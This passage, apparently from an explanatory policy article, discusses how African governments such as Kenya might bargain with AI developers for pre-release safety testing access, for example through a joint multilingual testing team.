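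Competition should get African governments better terms, as long as they can credibly accept another offer. Kenya has kept its options open by joining both the network of government AI testers that Britain coordinates and China's organisation, and by signing a declaration with Anthropic. But rivals can also make a country choose between them. A future American export rule, for example, might treat a data centre full of Chinese equipment as a security risk. Africa's 54 governments may also undercut one another if they negotiate separately.

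### Has anyone bargained for a say on frontier safety?

No African government seems to have done so. Congo used its minerals to seek investment and security, Kenya's health deal was about aid, and the African Group has mostly used its position in UN talks on AI to ask for funding and training. These choices fit the order of priorities in African AI policy. A government can usually trade a concession only once, so anything it gives up for early access to a model can't also be traded for a power line.

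Kenya's declaration with Anthropic could lead to access for researchers. But an agreement to cooperate is much weaker than a right to test a model before release and publish any failures.

Britain got early access to frontier models in 2024 without offering minerals. It had money, close ties with the companies and, most importantly, a government institute whose staff could find faults that developers wanted to know about. African states can't match that institute in every kind of test, but they have people who can tell whether a model gives dangerous advice in Hausa, Amharic or Wolof, and developers are short of such people.

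Kenya, Nigeria, Ethiopia and Senegal could, for example, form a joint team to test models in ten languages and offer each developer a confidential report within two weeks. In return, the team would get access before release and the right to publish a summary afterwards. Companies would find it awkward to refuse because they signed commitments in New Delhi that recognised the need for this kind of testing. But they could still hire speakers directly and keep the results private. Companies would be more likely to agree if the four governments also committed to buying AI only from those that took part.
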